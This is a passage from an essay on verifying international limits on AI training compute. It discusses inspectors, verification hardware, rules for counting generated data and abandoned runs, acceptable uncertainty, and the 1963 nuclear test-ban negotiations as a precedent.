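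Other writers think human inspectors could do much of the checking without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside a company's staff, question them and examine hardware and research projects. It argues that hiding an unapproved run would then be extremely hard. This is plausible where inspectors can read the job logs, but the Oxford initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Access to a whole laboratory also exposes the secrets discussed in the War on the Rocks article, so it seems better suited to a government inspecting its own companies than to rival states inspecting each other.

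Astral Codex Ten responds to a different worry, that chip inspections would lead to a surveillance state, by comparing them with US controls on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections under those controls without much burden on the public. The comparison helps with domestic objections, but chip inspections, unlike pharmacy records, could reveal to a foreign rival how quickly a country could build a powerful AI system.

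Expert estimates of when states could rely on verification hardware, collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, range from production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology today to confirm with confidence that China had stopped. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen, but a limit that lets ordinary AI work continue needs those tools from the start.

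### Complete rules and checkable rules

A counting rule that covers more activities gives developers fewer ways to keep compute out of the total, but it also gives inspectors more to check. Dishonest developers can leave out any item that inspectors can't check. In the invented programme, the cumulative total was 13.7, including 1.5 for private generated data. Under a limit of 13, an honest developer would have to change its plans, while one that hid the data would declare 12.2 and appear to comply.

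The parties could stop counting generated data and lower the limit to make up for it. For this programme, a limit of about 11.6 without the data would be as strict as 13 with it. Honest developers would no longer be at a disadvantage, but a developer that generated no data would lose part of its allowance for no reason. One that generated a lot of data would gain, and over time more developers would probably generate a lot.

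It would be better to keep generated data in the rule and assign a high default to any dataset without an inference log, as for parent models without records. Defaults work only for things an inspector can see, such as a dataset or starting weights with no history, so they don't cover abandoned runs, which may leave no trace in the finished model. The chip-hour balance can cover those runs through a separate limit on the company, because abandoned runs use chip-hours too.

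The parties also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Panda and McKeon warn against planning verification around the worst case, and think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. A compute agreement that had to rule out every run above 10^24 FLOP would require almost perfect records from a company with a million chips. Verification would be much easier if the parties accepted some risk of missing a run slightly over the limit, but could reliably detect one ten times larger.

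The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. According to the War on the Rocks article, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection, which both countries continued to conduct.
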